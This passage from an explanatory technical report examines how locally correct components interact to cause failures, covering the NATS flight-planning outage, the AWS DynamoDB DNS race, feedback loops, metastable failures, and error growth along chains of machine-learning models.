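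It still shows why a written contract is not enough. A number such as 10 is valid in either unit, so the navigation software had no reason to reject the figures it received. NASA's board found no sign that anyone had tested the program from end to end, or had used the specification properly in developing and testing it. The spacecraft's own software also calculated the velocity changes, correctly and in metric units, and sent them to Earth, but the navigators did not learn of this until long after launch. The board thought that comparing these figures with the tracking data early on might have exposed the error.

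### A duplicate name and an identical backup

On 28 August 2023 the UK's air traffic control company, NATS, could not process flight plans automatically for about six hours. Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with the 800 or so that the software handled at busy times, so NATS had to restrict flights. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which NATS's regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, commissioned, reports that the failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost £75 million to £100 million.

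The failure began with a valid flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris. An airline's plan lists waypoints, named positions along the route. Eurocontrol, the organisation that coordinates European air traffic, converts each plan to a European format that contains the original list and a second list with extra waypoints. A NATS program then extracts the part of the route that lies in UK airspace. According to NATS's preliminary report (2023), the program identifies the entry and exit points from the second list and looks for them in the original. Airlines don't have to name the exit point, so if it is missing from the original, the program tries the following waypoints in turn.

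On this flight, the original list contained neither the exit point nor the next waypoint. The third candidate was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The program found DVL in the original list, where it stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, about 4,000 nautical miles away. This result meant that the aircraft would leave UK airspace long before entering it. The program raised an error and disconnected itself so that no bad data could reach the controllers. The backup took over, processed the same plan with the same software and disconnected itself too. This all took about 20 seconds.

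The program was not locally correct, so the first shutdown was a component failure. More than 3,000 waypoints around the world share a code with another, and the industry knew about the problem. NATS had given the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, a design document with a rule that would have made the program ignore the American DVL, but the manufacturer accidentally left the rule out of the code. In its final report, NATS says that the steps in this document "were not fully formalised as requirements in their own right". Even if the rule was not a requirement, the program broke its specification, because it was formally required to work out the UK part of a route and did not do so for the Paris flight.

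Other components, which did work as designed, then turned one unreadable flight plan into a national disruption. The backup had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room because it was mainly meant to cover for hardware failures. It didn't protect against software mistakes, since two identical programs make the same mistake on the same input. Errors that coincide like this are called correlated errors.

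To avoid losing plans, the message switch that delivered them kept each one at the front of its queue until the processing program confirmed that it had handled the message. Once the program had disconnected itself, it could not send that confirmation, so whenever engineers restored the connection, the switch sent the same plan again and the program shut down again. The CAA review concludes that both systems "were operating as they were designed to do".

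Each rule was a sensible precaution on its own. Losing a flight plan is dangerous, partly because later messages may amend it, and so is showing a controller a false one. Together, the rules let one bad plan block all the others until a person moved it out of the way, which took more than four hours. NATS's engineers knew each system well, but Frequentis Comsoft's engineers better understood how the two connected, and found a solution within about half an hour of NATS calling them.

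NATS defended the decision to shut down, arguing that the program could not determine whether one plan was faulty or many. It also argued that nobody could reasonably have predicted the incident. The program had processed over 15 million plans without trouble, and the failure required six conditions to coincide. However, NATS had foreseen duplicate waypoints, and the review panel would have expected someone to test that the code handled them. Frequentis Comsoft conceded that, with hindsight, the design should not have allowed a plan that had stopped the primary system to reach the backup. Writing different software for the backup would have been another remedy, but NATS considered it too expensive for processing flight plans, and neither company knew of an air traffic service that had done it.

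### The US flight grounding of November 2026

A nationwide halt to US flight departures on 13 November 2026 may be another interaction failure, but the parties involved disagree about the cause. A contractor, L3Harris, was installing a new router for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas. Soon afterwards, about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds overwhelmed older parts of the network. Radar and communications became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic, and the FAA stopped departures for more than four hours.

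L3Harris blames the ground stop on an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent change from copper wire to fibre, according to Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026). It has asked the router's manufacturer to change the software, but the manufacturer says the device "functioned as it was configured by the installer". FAA head Bryan Bedford told Congress that the fibre line was flawed and that a technician had forced the installation through despite trouble configuring the router, according to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026). Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy also blames L3Harris, and his department has asked its inspector general to investigate the company, ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports.

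Only L3Harris describes a pure interaction failure, and it has an obvious interest in doing so. A router installed in Texas a few weeks earlier also had problems, which supports L3Harris's account because a bad line and an impatient technician in Arkansas would not explain them. But L3Harris also says that it has completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic, so any incompatibility must depend on particular conditions. Both accounts may be partly right. A poor installation could have started the flood, and a mismatch between old and new equipment could have let it spread from one remote site to most of the country.

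## Stale information and feedback loops between automated controllers

A component can read correct information, interpret it correctly and still do harm if the information goes out of date before the component acts on it. An outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, began this way at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025. It lasted until 2:20 p.m. the next day and disrupted many companies that rent computing from AWS's Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* traces the outage to an unlikely interaction between two copies of the same program.

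The program helps customers reach DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. To connect to DynamoDB, a computer looks up the service's name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory, and receives the numerical address of a load balancer, a machine that spreads requests over many servers. DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in each region, and their DNS records change constantly as AWS adds capacity and hardware fails, so AWS has automated the updates. A component called the planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan, which lists the ones to use and each one's share of the traffic. Another component, the enactor, applies the plan by changing the records in Route 53, AWS's DNS service.

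Three enactors do the same work in separate groups of data centres, so that updates continue if one fails. Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, explains the design in a talk transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The designers considered it safe for two enactors to make the same update at once, because making it twice has the same effect as making it once. They still gave each endpoint (a name that customers connect to) a lock that let only one enactor change it at a time, because simultaneous changes are hard to reason about. They decided against a single lock for all the endpoints, which would have been more complicated. One enactor could therefore be stuck at one endpoint while another worked through the rest.

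Before applying a plan, an enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the one in place. On 19 October one enactor passed this check with, say, plan 110, and was then unusually delayed, retrying its update at several endpoints. Meanwhile the planner produced many more plans. A second enactor took the latest, say plan 145, quickly applied it at every endpoint and started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one just applied. At the same time, the first enactor reached DynamoDB's main endpoint for the region and replaced plan 145 with plan 110. The clean-up then deleted plan 110 because it was much older than plan 145.

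The main endpoint now pointed to a plan that no longer existed. A lookup returned neither an error nor an address, so nobody could open a new connection. No enactor could apply later plans, so the automation could not repair the record. Engineers identified DNS as the source after 50 minutes and had restored all the records by 2:25 a.m. Howard says the record names slowed the engineers down. The names were long random identifiers, which had seemed a good choice when only machines read them.

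### Checking first and acting later

In a check-then-act race, a component checks a condition and then acts as if it still holds, although another component can change it in between. Checking more often shortens the gap between the check and the action but does not eliminate it. The reliable remedy is to make the check part of the action, so that the system storing the data accepts a change only if the condition is true at that moment.

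The enactors' locks already worked like this. According to Kazuya's transcript, each batch of changes began with an instruction to delete the lock record, specifying the contents the enactor expected it to have. If the record had changed, Route 53 rejected the whole batch. This ensured that an enactor still held the lock when it wrote to an endpoint, but not that its plan was still the newest. A similar condition on the plan number would presumably have stopped plan 110.

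Younas (2025) reproduced the race with a model checker, a program that explores the different orders in which the steps of a simplified system can happen. Demirbas (2025), in *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition*, translated Younas's model into another modeling language with ChatGPT's help. The first translation treated an enactor's work as a single step that nothing could interrupt, so the race could not occur. After Demirbas split the work into receiving a plan, applying it and cleaning up, the checker found a sequence that deletes the plan in use. A model checker can therefore miss a race if the person writing the model doesn't think of the interruption. Younas and Demirbas both wrote their models after AWS had explained what went wrong.

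### Was each enactor locally correct?

The "latent defect" that AWS blames in the automation is hard to place in any one component. On its own, the slow enactor's mistake would have mattered little, because an enactor would soon have replaced plan 110 with a newer plan. The clean-up would also have been harmless if no endpoint had been using plan 110. The clean-up relied on very old plans never being in use, but the enactors guaranteed only that a plan was newer than the existing one when they checked.

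This part of the outage was an interaction failure if the enactor's specification was to check once at the start, because flawless programs following the same rules would also have emptied the record. If the specification was never to replace a newer plan with an older one, the slow enactor violated it. AWS's account describes what the enactors did but does not give their specification.

Computer Enhance's *DynamoDB, Don't Leave Me Hanging!* argues that the race only exposed the real bug: the enactors stopped working once the current plan was missing. Before installing a new plan, an enactor saves the existing one so that engineers can return to it, and the code failed when there was no plan to save. If the enactors had kept working, one of them would soon have installed a valid plan and the outage would have been brief. Accidentally deleting the record would have caused the same outage without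 any race.

This argument is persuasive about how long the DynamoDB failure lasted. AWS says that it designed the enactor to allow recovery "in any scenario", and a component with that purpose needs to handle a missing record, even if its contract assumed that a current plan always exists and the clean-up broke that assumption. Running three enactors did not help because all three had the same weakness, just as the backup in the British air traffic failure had the same weakness as the primary system.

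### How the outage spread

DynamoDB recovered after about two and a half hours, but the wider outage lasted almost twelve hours more. Much of the delay came from automated systems whose normal responses to problems interfered with recovery.

One of these systems manages the physical machines behind EC2, AWS's service for renting out virtual servers. It holds a lease on each machine and renews the lease by checking the machine's state every few minutes. EC2 starts new virtual servers only on machines with a current lease. The check depends on DynamoDB, so leases gradually expired while DynamoDB was unreachable. Virtual servers that were already running kept running normally.

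When DynamoDB returned, the system tried to re-establish leases across the whole region. It had so many to re-establish that attempts timed out before finishing, and it queued new attempts. It made no progress, and the engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. they limited the incoming work and began restarting the computers that managed the leases, which emptied their queues. All the machines had leases again by 5:28.

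New virtual servers could now start, but a backlog in another system delayed their network settings. AWS's network load balancers rely on a health-check system that regularly tests computers and takes out of service any that fail. It was testing new servers before their settings had arrived, so healthy equipment alternately failed and passed checks, going in and out of service each time. The extra work slowed the health checks, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that removed still more capacity. At 9:36 a.m. the engineers switched off the automatic failover. The healthy equipment came back into service, and the connection errors stopped.

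Automatic repair also backfired in Redshift, AWS's service for analysing large datasets. When the computers in a Redshift cluster could not renew their login credentials, the automation tried to replace them. No replacements were available, so the clusters stayed half-modified and unusable, some until the early morning of 21 October. AWS's support site failed for a different reason. AWS had designed it to bypass an account-information system if that system did not respond successfully. The system responded with invalid information, so the site did not bypass it and locked out legitimate customers.

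Removing a server that fails its health check makes sense when a few servers break independently. But a failed check shows only that the server did not answer properly, and during this outage checks usually failed because a network setting arrived late. AWS is now adding rate limits, including one on how much capacity a load balancer can remove during a failover.

### Loop gain

In both the lease system and the health checks, part of the problem returned to the system as new work, creating a feedback loop. The loop gain is the factor by which a disturbance is multiplied on each trip around the loop. The disturbance grows if the gain is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1.

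Two booksellers on Amazon provided a clear example in 2011. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how a researcher in Eisen's biology laboratory looked for a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, but a seller called profnath was asking $1,730,045.91 for one of the two new copies, and bordeebook was asking $2,198,177.95 (Solon, 2011) for the other.

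Eisen followed the prices and worked out the rules behind them. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Together, the two rules multiplied bordeebook's price by 0.9983 × 1.270589 each day, a loop gain of about 1.268. After n days, a starting price of p becomes about p × 1.268ⁿ.

| Cycles | Growth factor | Bordeebook's price |
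|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $2.2 million |
| 1 | 1.27 | $2.8 million |
| 3 | 2.04 | $4.5 million |
| 7 | 5.28 | $11.6 million |
| 10 | 10.78 | $23.7 million |

Ten cycles brought the price to $23,698,655.93 on 18 April, the highest that Eisen recorded. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97. Resetting the prices did not change the loop gain, so if both sellers had kept their rules, the price would have returned to its peak in about 51 days.

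Each rule made sense for its seller. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if anyone ordered, so it had to charge a good deal more than profnath. Neither program malfunctioned, so this is a pure interaction failure. Neither rule makes prices explode by itself, because the gain depends on both rules. With profnath's rule fixed, any markup by bordeebook above about 0.17% would have made prices rise. If both sellers had undercut each other by 0.17%, the gain would have been about 0.997, and their prices would have halved roughly every 200 cycles. Upper and lower price limits in either program would have stopped both the rise and the fall.

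The booksellers' loop repeated once a day, so people could watch it for over a week before it cost anyone money. Loops between trading programs, like those in the 2010 "flash crash" of US share prices, leave far less time.

### Metastable failures

The booksellers' loop gain was constant, but in many computer systems it depends on how busy the system is. Such a system can run well for years and then, after a temporary shock, get stuck in a state from which it does not recover by itself. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) named these failures "metastable" and described examples from years of running large systems. Often the system stays stuck because of retries, in which programs repeat unanswered requests.

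*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu et al., 2026) simulates a server that can handle 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. A client program repeats each unanswered request every four steps. If more than 20 requests stay unanswered, more than five repeats arrive per step, which, added to the 30 new requests, exceeds the server's capacity. The server catches up after a short surge in demand, but after a longer one the queue keeps growing even though demand has returned to 30, because the server spends much of its time answering repeats of requests it has already answered.

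*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) describes a database that can handle 300 requests per second. Its operators add a cache, a fast store of recent answers, which handles 90% of requests, so the system can serve 3,000 per second. If the cache loses its contents, all 3,000 requests per second reach the database. They time out, so no answers come back to refill the cache, and the overload continues after the cache is working again.

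The same paper derives a safe level of load. If overload can multiply the work by at most w and does not reduce capacity, a system whose normal load is below its capacity divided by w always recovers once the trigger ends. A program that may retry each request twice can triple the work, so the system is safe below a third of its capacity. With unlimited retries, no level is safe. Operators usually run their systems well above the safe level because idle computers are expensive.

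Huang and colleagues read hundreds of public incident reports to find out how common these failures are. They describe 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, including one they studied from inside Twitter, and count at least four among 15 major AWS outages in a decade. Retries sustained more than half of the failures in the public reports, and engineers dealt with over 55% by shedding load, which means turning some of the work away. About 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors, such as faulty configurations or undetected bugs, and about 35% were sudden increases in load.

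During a test at Twitter at peak load on a busy day, longer queues filled the computers' memory, so the software spent more time clearing out unused data. This slowed the work and lengthened the queues further. Retries were not the cause. The service did not return to its required success rate until engineers restarted it.

These cases show that metastable failures happen at many organisations and can be severe, but the counts are approximate because public reports often lack detail and Huang and colleagues mark several cases as only plausible. One of their 22, a database cluster running at 10% to 30% of capacity, does not meet their definition because it recovered by itself when the trigger was removed. Brooker (2021) thinks Bronson and colleagues overstate the novelty of the idea, since similar loops are well known in control engineering, health care and operations research.

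Huang and colleagues write that the root cause of a metastable failure is not a specific bug or hardware fault. This is true of the feedback loop that sustains the failure, but a bug or fault often triggers it. Fixing the faulty component beforehand would have prevented many of these incidents, but the system would have remained vulnerable to the next surge in demand. Well-tested products running on their normal settings can also form a loop. *RetryGuard* (2025) describes an experiment in which Lambda, AWS's service for running small programs, wrote to DynamoDB with AWS's default retry settings. Lambda adapted to the traffic almost immediately, but DynamoDB took nearly 20 minutes to stabilise, and its cost rose by about 20% because it added more capacity than it needed.

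### Controllers that destabilise each other

Farahbakhsh and colleagues object that earlier work treats metastable failures as a form of overload, when they can have other symptoms. They look for components that each move towards a good state when left alone but push one another away from it when connected. They prove that, in their model, a metastable failure requires a cycle of such components. Whether the cycle leads to a failure also depends on the order in which the components act.

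The main case comes from a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A program called the cluster manager was meant to keep a minimum number of servers active. Active servers regularly sent it a signal, and if one server's signal didn't arrive, the manager put it to sleep and woke an idle one. Some servers crashed, and the rest became so busy that they stopped sending signals on time. The manager put them to sleep faster than their replacements could wake up. With too few active servers to share the load, the replacements also became too busy to send signals, and the manager put them to sleep too. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed ones had recovered, much as AWS's equipment went in and out of service during the 2025 outage.

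In the redesigned manager, a server goes to sleep only after its replacements have had time to wake. A proof shows that the manager returns to the minimum number of servers after any temporary series of crashes. The proof assumes that a server stops being overloaded as soon as enough others are active, and that engineers have correctly estimated how long waking takes. In the simulated retry problem, the server can clear the backlog without extra capacity if it answers new requests before repeats.

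Other loops are harder to foresee because they run partly outside the software. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe an incident in which an air-conditioning failure caused a server to overheat, and a temperature-control program put it to sleep. The load balancer treated the sleeping server as idle and sent it more work, which kept it hot. Each program managed its own variable, but the loop involved both load and temperature, and software designers rarely model temperature.

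### Finding loops before deployment

*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining mathematical models of queues with simulations to predict when a service is vulnerable to such failures, which requires someone to build a model of the service. *CSnake* (Qian, Tan and Zhang, 2026) instead searches for feedback loops in the real code, using tests the service's developers have already written.

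Ordinary fault injection, in which testers deliberately cause an error to see what happens, often misses these loops because no single test meets all the conditions for a complete loop. The tool CSnake looks for one link at a time. It runs a test normally, runs it again with an artificial delay or error, and records any further errors that appear only in the second run. If fault A causes B in one test, B causes C in another and C causes A in a third, CSnake joins the three results into a loop. Before joining two results, it compares what the program was doing around the shared fault in each test, to avoid combining conditions that could never occur together.

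CSnake found a feedback loop in HBase, a database that spreads its tables over many servers. Under heavy load, a server can fail to take on a new piece of a table, and HBase then stops counting that server as available. One of HBase's load balancers needs at least three available servers, so it can stop working when a server drops out. HBase responds by retrying the assignment indefinitely, which adds to the load. CSnake found the links in this loop in three separate tests. The first assigned many pieces of tables, the second used a cluster of only three servers, and the third ran long enough for the retries to show.

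Qian and colleagues report 15 previously unknown loops in five widely used systems (they count two versions of one system separately). Injecting one fault and checking whether it caused the same fault again would have missed 11 of the 15. Developers have confirmed five of the loops and fixed two of those five, so only the researchers' judgement supports the other ten.

CSnake also raises many false alarms. It reported 121 groups of similar loops, and the researchers judged 17 of them genuine, including two duplicates. Allowing at most one artificial delay per loop reduced the total to 54 groups, 16 of them genuine. Many of the false alarms described competition for resources that developers already knew about and accepted. The researchers say that someone who knows the system can dismiss these fairly easily, and that checking 54 reports before a release is a small burden compared with a long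 outage.

CSnake can find only links that an existing test can produce. Finding a loop between two systems requires tests that run both, and such tests are scarce, as Tang and colleagues found with Spark. CSnake also needs access to the code. Qian and colleagues' main illustration is an AWS failure from July 2024 in which overloaded servers sent their status reports late, an automated manager removed them as unhealthy, and their data then overloaded the servers that received it. They could not test whether CSnake would have found that loop, because AWS's code and tests are private.

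## How errors grow along a chain of machine-learning models

An engineer can write down what a payment program should do with every order it receives, but nobody can do this for a program that recognises pedestrians in photographs. Developers instead train a model on examples and measure how often it is right on other examples they have set aside. Its specification is in effect a score, such as 95% of test images correct, so the model can meet its specification while getting one test image in twenty wrong.

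For a trained model, "locally correct" describes average performance. A locally correct model can still be wrong about the one image that leads to an accident, which makes it harder to distinguish an interaction failure from an error that other components pass on. Two models with the same score are not interchangeable, since they may be wrong about different images. The score also applies only to inputs like those in the test, but in a pipeline the inputs often come from another model and change whenever someone updates that model.

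### Multiplying success rates

If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all of them succeed with probability pⁿ. For ten steps at 90%, that is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A pipeline of ten components can therefore fail about two times in three even when each component meets a 90% target.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula to find how long a chain can get before its success rate drops to one half. The answer is ln 0.5 / ln p steps, where p is the success rate of each step. This is about 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%, so a gain of less than one percentage point per step makes the chain ten times as long. The formula assumes, often wrongly, that every step has the same success rate whatever happened before it, and that a single error ruins the result because nothing later corrects it.

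If the steps' failures are not independent, their individual success rates are a poor guide to the pipeline's. When ten steps each succeed on 90% of inputs, the pipeline succeeds on 90% if they all fail on the same inputs, but on none if exactly one step fails on each input. A blurred scan is often difficult for several models at once, so the product rule underestimates the pipeline's success rate. This overlap in failures is harmful, though, when one model is supposed to check another.

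The success rate of a step can also change along the chain. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best model in this test had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more new mistakes. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect, and the best of those tested in 2025, GPT-5, carried out over 2,100 steps in a single turn.

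Reasoning models have a different problem. They can make more errors on the same steps when the task is longer. Zhao (2026) measured this on chains of simple arithmetic in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. One model had to calculate either 24 or 48 values, and the first 24 were the same in both tasks. It got all of those 24 right in 697 of 800 runs of the short task, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. By the product rule, a success rate of 87% on 24 steps implies 76% on 48, but Zhao's figures imply that at most 22% of the long runs were right to the end. A second model's success rate on its shared first steps dropped even more, so step success rates measured on short tasks can be badly misleading about long ones.

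Recovery changes the result far more, in the opposite direction. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had language models solve the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs, in 1,048,575 moves. The system made a separate model call for each move, with only the information needed for that move, and repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of any other. If a single call is right with probability p and only one wrong answer competes with the right one, the vote is wrong with probability 1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ).

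If each call gives the right move 99% of the time, a million moves without voting would almost certainly include an error. Requiring the winning answer to lead by three votes reduces the error rate to about one in a million per move, which gives a 34% chance of a perfect solution. A lead of four raises that chance to 99%. The method requires that someone has already divided the task into small steps and that the right answer is the most likely one at every step. Repeating a call does not help if the model usually makes the same mistake, so the system also discards answers with signs of trouble, such as a faulty format.

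Not every error ruins the final output. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) says that language models' long outputs do stay coherent, and argues that only a small share of the tokens (words or parts of words) carry the meaning that later text depends on. It disputes the claim that language models must fail at long texts because a 1% error rate per token leaves only a 37% chance that 100 tokens are all correct.

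Even when the product rule holds for each task, it can fail for a collection of them. Suppose that half of all tasks have steps that succeed 99% of the time and the other half have steps that succeed 80% of the time. Over ten steps, the average success rate is 51%. Over twenty, it is 41%, higher than the 26% that squaring 51% would give, because most of the difficult tasks have already failed by step ten and most of those remaining are easy. This matters for a debate about AI agents. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent's chance of failing is constant for each minute that the task would take a person. By 2026, Ord had concluded that the chance probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao proves that curves of success against task length cannot establish such a fall, since a mixture of easy and difficult tasks can produce the same curve.

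### Errors that have a size

The product rule treats each step as right or wrong, but many models output quantities, such as distances, and a later stage can shrink or magnify an error in them. Let eᵢ be the error in what stage i receives, Lᵢ the factor by which the stage magnifies it, and dᵢ the error that the stage adds. The error it passes on is then

eᵢ₊₁ = Lᵢeᵢ + dᵢ

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives this as an upper bound, because errors can partly cancel. Over the whole chain, the final error is at most the sum of the errors each stage adds, with each error first multiplied by the factors of all later stages.

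Take chains in which the first input is perfect and every stage adds an error of 1.

| Stages | Error if L = 0.5 | Error if L = 1 | Error if L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 5 | 31 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 10 | 1,023 |

Suppose each stage multiplies the error it receives by L and adds an error of d. If d is 1 and L is 0.5, the total error never exceeds 2, however long the chain. For any L below 1, the limit is d / (1 − L). If L is 2, the error roughly doubles at every stage. The value of L also affects which repairs help most, because about half of the final error comes from the last stage when L is 0.5 and from the first stage when L is 2. In the second case, a small improvement to the first stage reduces the final error more than a large one near the end.

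A stage that adds no error of its own can still cause most of the final error by enlarging an error in its input. For example, two cameras mounted side by side can measure an object's distance from the shift in its position between the two images. This shift is called the disparity, and the distance is a constant divided by it. Suppose the constant is 400. A disparity of 40 means a distance of 10 m, and misreading it as 39 gives 10.3 m. A disparity of 10 means 40 m, and misreading it as 9 gives 44.4 m. The formula is exact, but the same small misreading produces an error about 17 times as large for the more distant object. Rocha and colleagues are right that a chain made entirely of exact stages stays exact, but an exact stage can still enlarge the error from an approximate stage before it.

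The factor L can also depend on the size of the error. A program that matches misspelt street names to an official list corrects small errors, but a larger error can make it choose the wrong street.

Whether errors add up also depends on their direction. If ten stages with L = 1 each add an error of typical size 1, and the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the total is typically about 3.2 rather than 10. *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* (2026) gives the exact formula for correlated errors, which includes a term for each pair of stages. It reduces to one term per stage only when the errors are uncorrelated and average zero.

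*Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) measured these factors in a robot-control model. The final stage shrank disturbances to about 9% of their size, but earlier stages amplified them so much that the model as a whole magnified them about 49 times. An engineer who examined only the final stage would have called the design stable.

In *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to carry out algorithms such as finding the shortest path through a network. They compared each model's error when it built on its own earlier steps with its error when it was given the correct ones. The gap between the two widened rapidly over six steps, and a bound on it calculated from the magnification factors grew exponentially. The bound roughly matched the shape of the gap's growth but can be useless for estimating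 its size. It was about 8 times the real gap for one model and at least 100,000 times for two others. Li and colleagues also prove that a simple model trained to imitate gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly corrects an estimate, learns magnification factors below 1 and ends with almost no error.

The recursion is hard to apply to someone else's pipeline. To measure L, a tester has to feed a stage two slightly different inputs and compare the outputs. *What Can a Leaderboard Certify?* (2026) notes that published pipelines do not allow this, because outsiders can read the intermediate results in the logs but cannot set them.

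### Better parts and a worse whole

Improving one component can make a pipeline worse, although both formulas suggest that it can't. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, found this in a system that wrote captions for photographs. A detector listed words for what was in the picture, a language model wrote 500 likely captions from those words alone, and a reranker chose the caption that best fitted the picture. The researchers paid people to correct the output of one component at a time, ran the rest of the pipeline on the corrected output, and had people judge the captions for 1,000 images.

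| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The designers had assumed that the detector was a better target than the reranker. Correcting only the detector's verbs lowered the figure to 57.1%, a drop of seven images that could be chance, but individual cases show how such a loss can happen. The detector had wrongly listed a computer in a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. When people removed the computer from the list, the caption got worse, because the language model rated a teddy bear in glasses as improbable and wrote about a person instead.

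Nushi and colleagues call this dependence of one model on another's behavior entanglement, and it makes blame for an error hard to assign. For example, one caption mentioned a blender that was not in the picture. The detector listed "blender" with a low score, the language model built an odd sentence around the word, and the reranker chose that sentence despite the low score.

The captioning system is now a historical example, since a single modern model can describe a picture directly, but pipelines of language models have the same problem. *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription* (2026) reports that the component that routed requests to tools was most responsible for a pipeline's failures, yet was the worst one to patch. Correcting an earlier component, which rewrote the user's query, worked better with all three model families tested. This may be because later components had adapted to the faults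 of earlier ones, though the evidence is only suggestive.

The captioning pipeline's language model also had to work without the picture, and *The Decomposition Tax* (2026) measures how much performance drops when a stage lacks the original input. It compares solving mathematics problems in stages with solving them in a single call to the same model, and finds that the staged pipelines lose up to 40.5 percentage points. Where the single call was clearly better, showing a later stage the original problem again typically recovered 63% of the loss. On one of the two problem sets, adding other text instead recovered nothing, which is good evidence that the missing information caused the loss. Rewriting the instruction for one stage raised one model's loss from 4.5 points to 36.5.

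### Self-defeating improvements

In the captioning study, people had to simulate the better components. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, studied the effects of replacing a real model with one that scores better on its own test, then retraining every model that depends on it. They call the replacement a self-defeating improvement if a downstream model still gets worse.

To explain how this can happen, they measure how far a system falls short of the best possible result on the downstream task and divide that shortfall into three errors.

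| Error | What it measures | How a better upstream model can increase it |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream error | The loss that would remain even with the best possible downstream model | A model gets better at telling cats from dogs by giving all dogs the same output, which is useless for identifying breeds |
| Downstream approximation error | The extra loss because this type of downstream model cannot represent the best solution | The new output requires a curved boundary between two classes, but the downstream model can draw only straight ones |
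| Downstream estimation error | The extra loss because training data are limited | The new boundary takes more examples to learn than the developers have |

When a downstream model uses two upstream models, part of the upstream error depends on how well the two fit together. Wu and colleagues call this part the upstream compatibility error. If an update makes one model's predictions identical to the other's, the downstream model loses the extra information it got from having two sources, even if the update made that model more accurate.

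The experiment measured distance with two cameras. One model estimated disparity, a fixed formula converted disparity into distances, and other models used those distances to detect cars and pedestrians. The researchers trained the baseline disparity model to minimise errors in distance, and a second version to minimise errors in disparity. Because the test measured disparity, the second version did better, with an average error of 1.21 against 1.28. The researchers trained new detectors for each version and measured their average precision, a score out of 100 that rises as detectors find more objects and raise fewer false alarms.

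Car-detection scores fell from 39.9 to 38.8 with one type of detector and from 33.6 to 32.8 with another. These drops are small, but a second scoring method also showed losses of about one point for the same detectors. The new model had become more accurate within 20 m but less accurate beyond that. This improved its score on its own test, but it probably hurt car detection because most cars were far away, where the formula magnifies errors in disparity.

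The pedestrian result had a different cause. Wu and colleagues scored the detectors only on pedestrians within 20 m, where the disparity estimates had improved, yet one detector's score fell from 34.4 to 27.6. The other detector's score hardly changed, although it fell by about two points when the researchers scored positions as seen from above. Both detectors had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose outlines were now noisier, and this apparently harmed what they learned about nearby ones. When the researchers trained them only on nearby pedestrians, the new disparity model gave better results with both detectors.

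In the car result, the disparity model arguably had not improved, because its developers had used the wrong metric. Upstream accuracy does matter, since perfect disparity would have raised the first car score to 68.1. But a shared model may have hundreds of downstream users, and a metric that suits one may not suit another. The choice of metric also does not explain the pedestrian result, where the estimates had become more accurate at the relevant distances.

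*ZeroGraph* (2026) describes a more extreme case inside a single language model. Training the blocks of GPT-2 Large separately used less than half the memory of ordinary training, and local measures looked good, but the assembled model predicted only 5.7% of tokens correctly, against 34.9% for the ordinary version. *Optimas* (2025) proposes preventing such mismatches by giving each component of a pipeline a local score trained to agree with the performance of the whole. Developers can then improve one component without running the entire pipeline each time, though the approach depends on how well the local scores continue to agree with overall performance.

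### Errors in the parts and errors in the assembly

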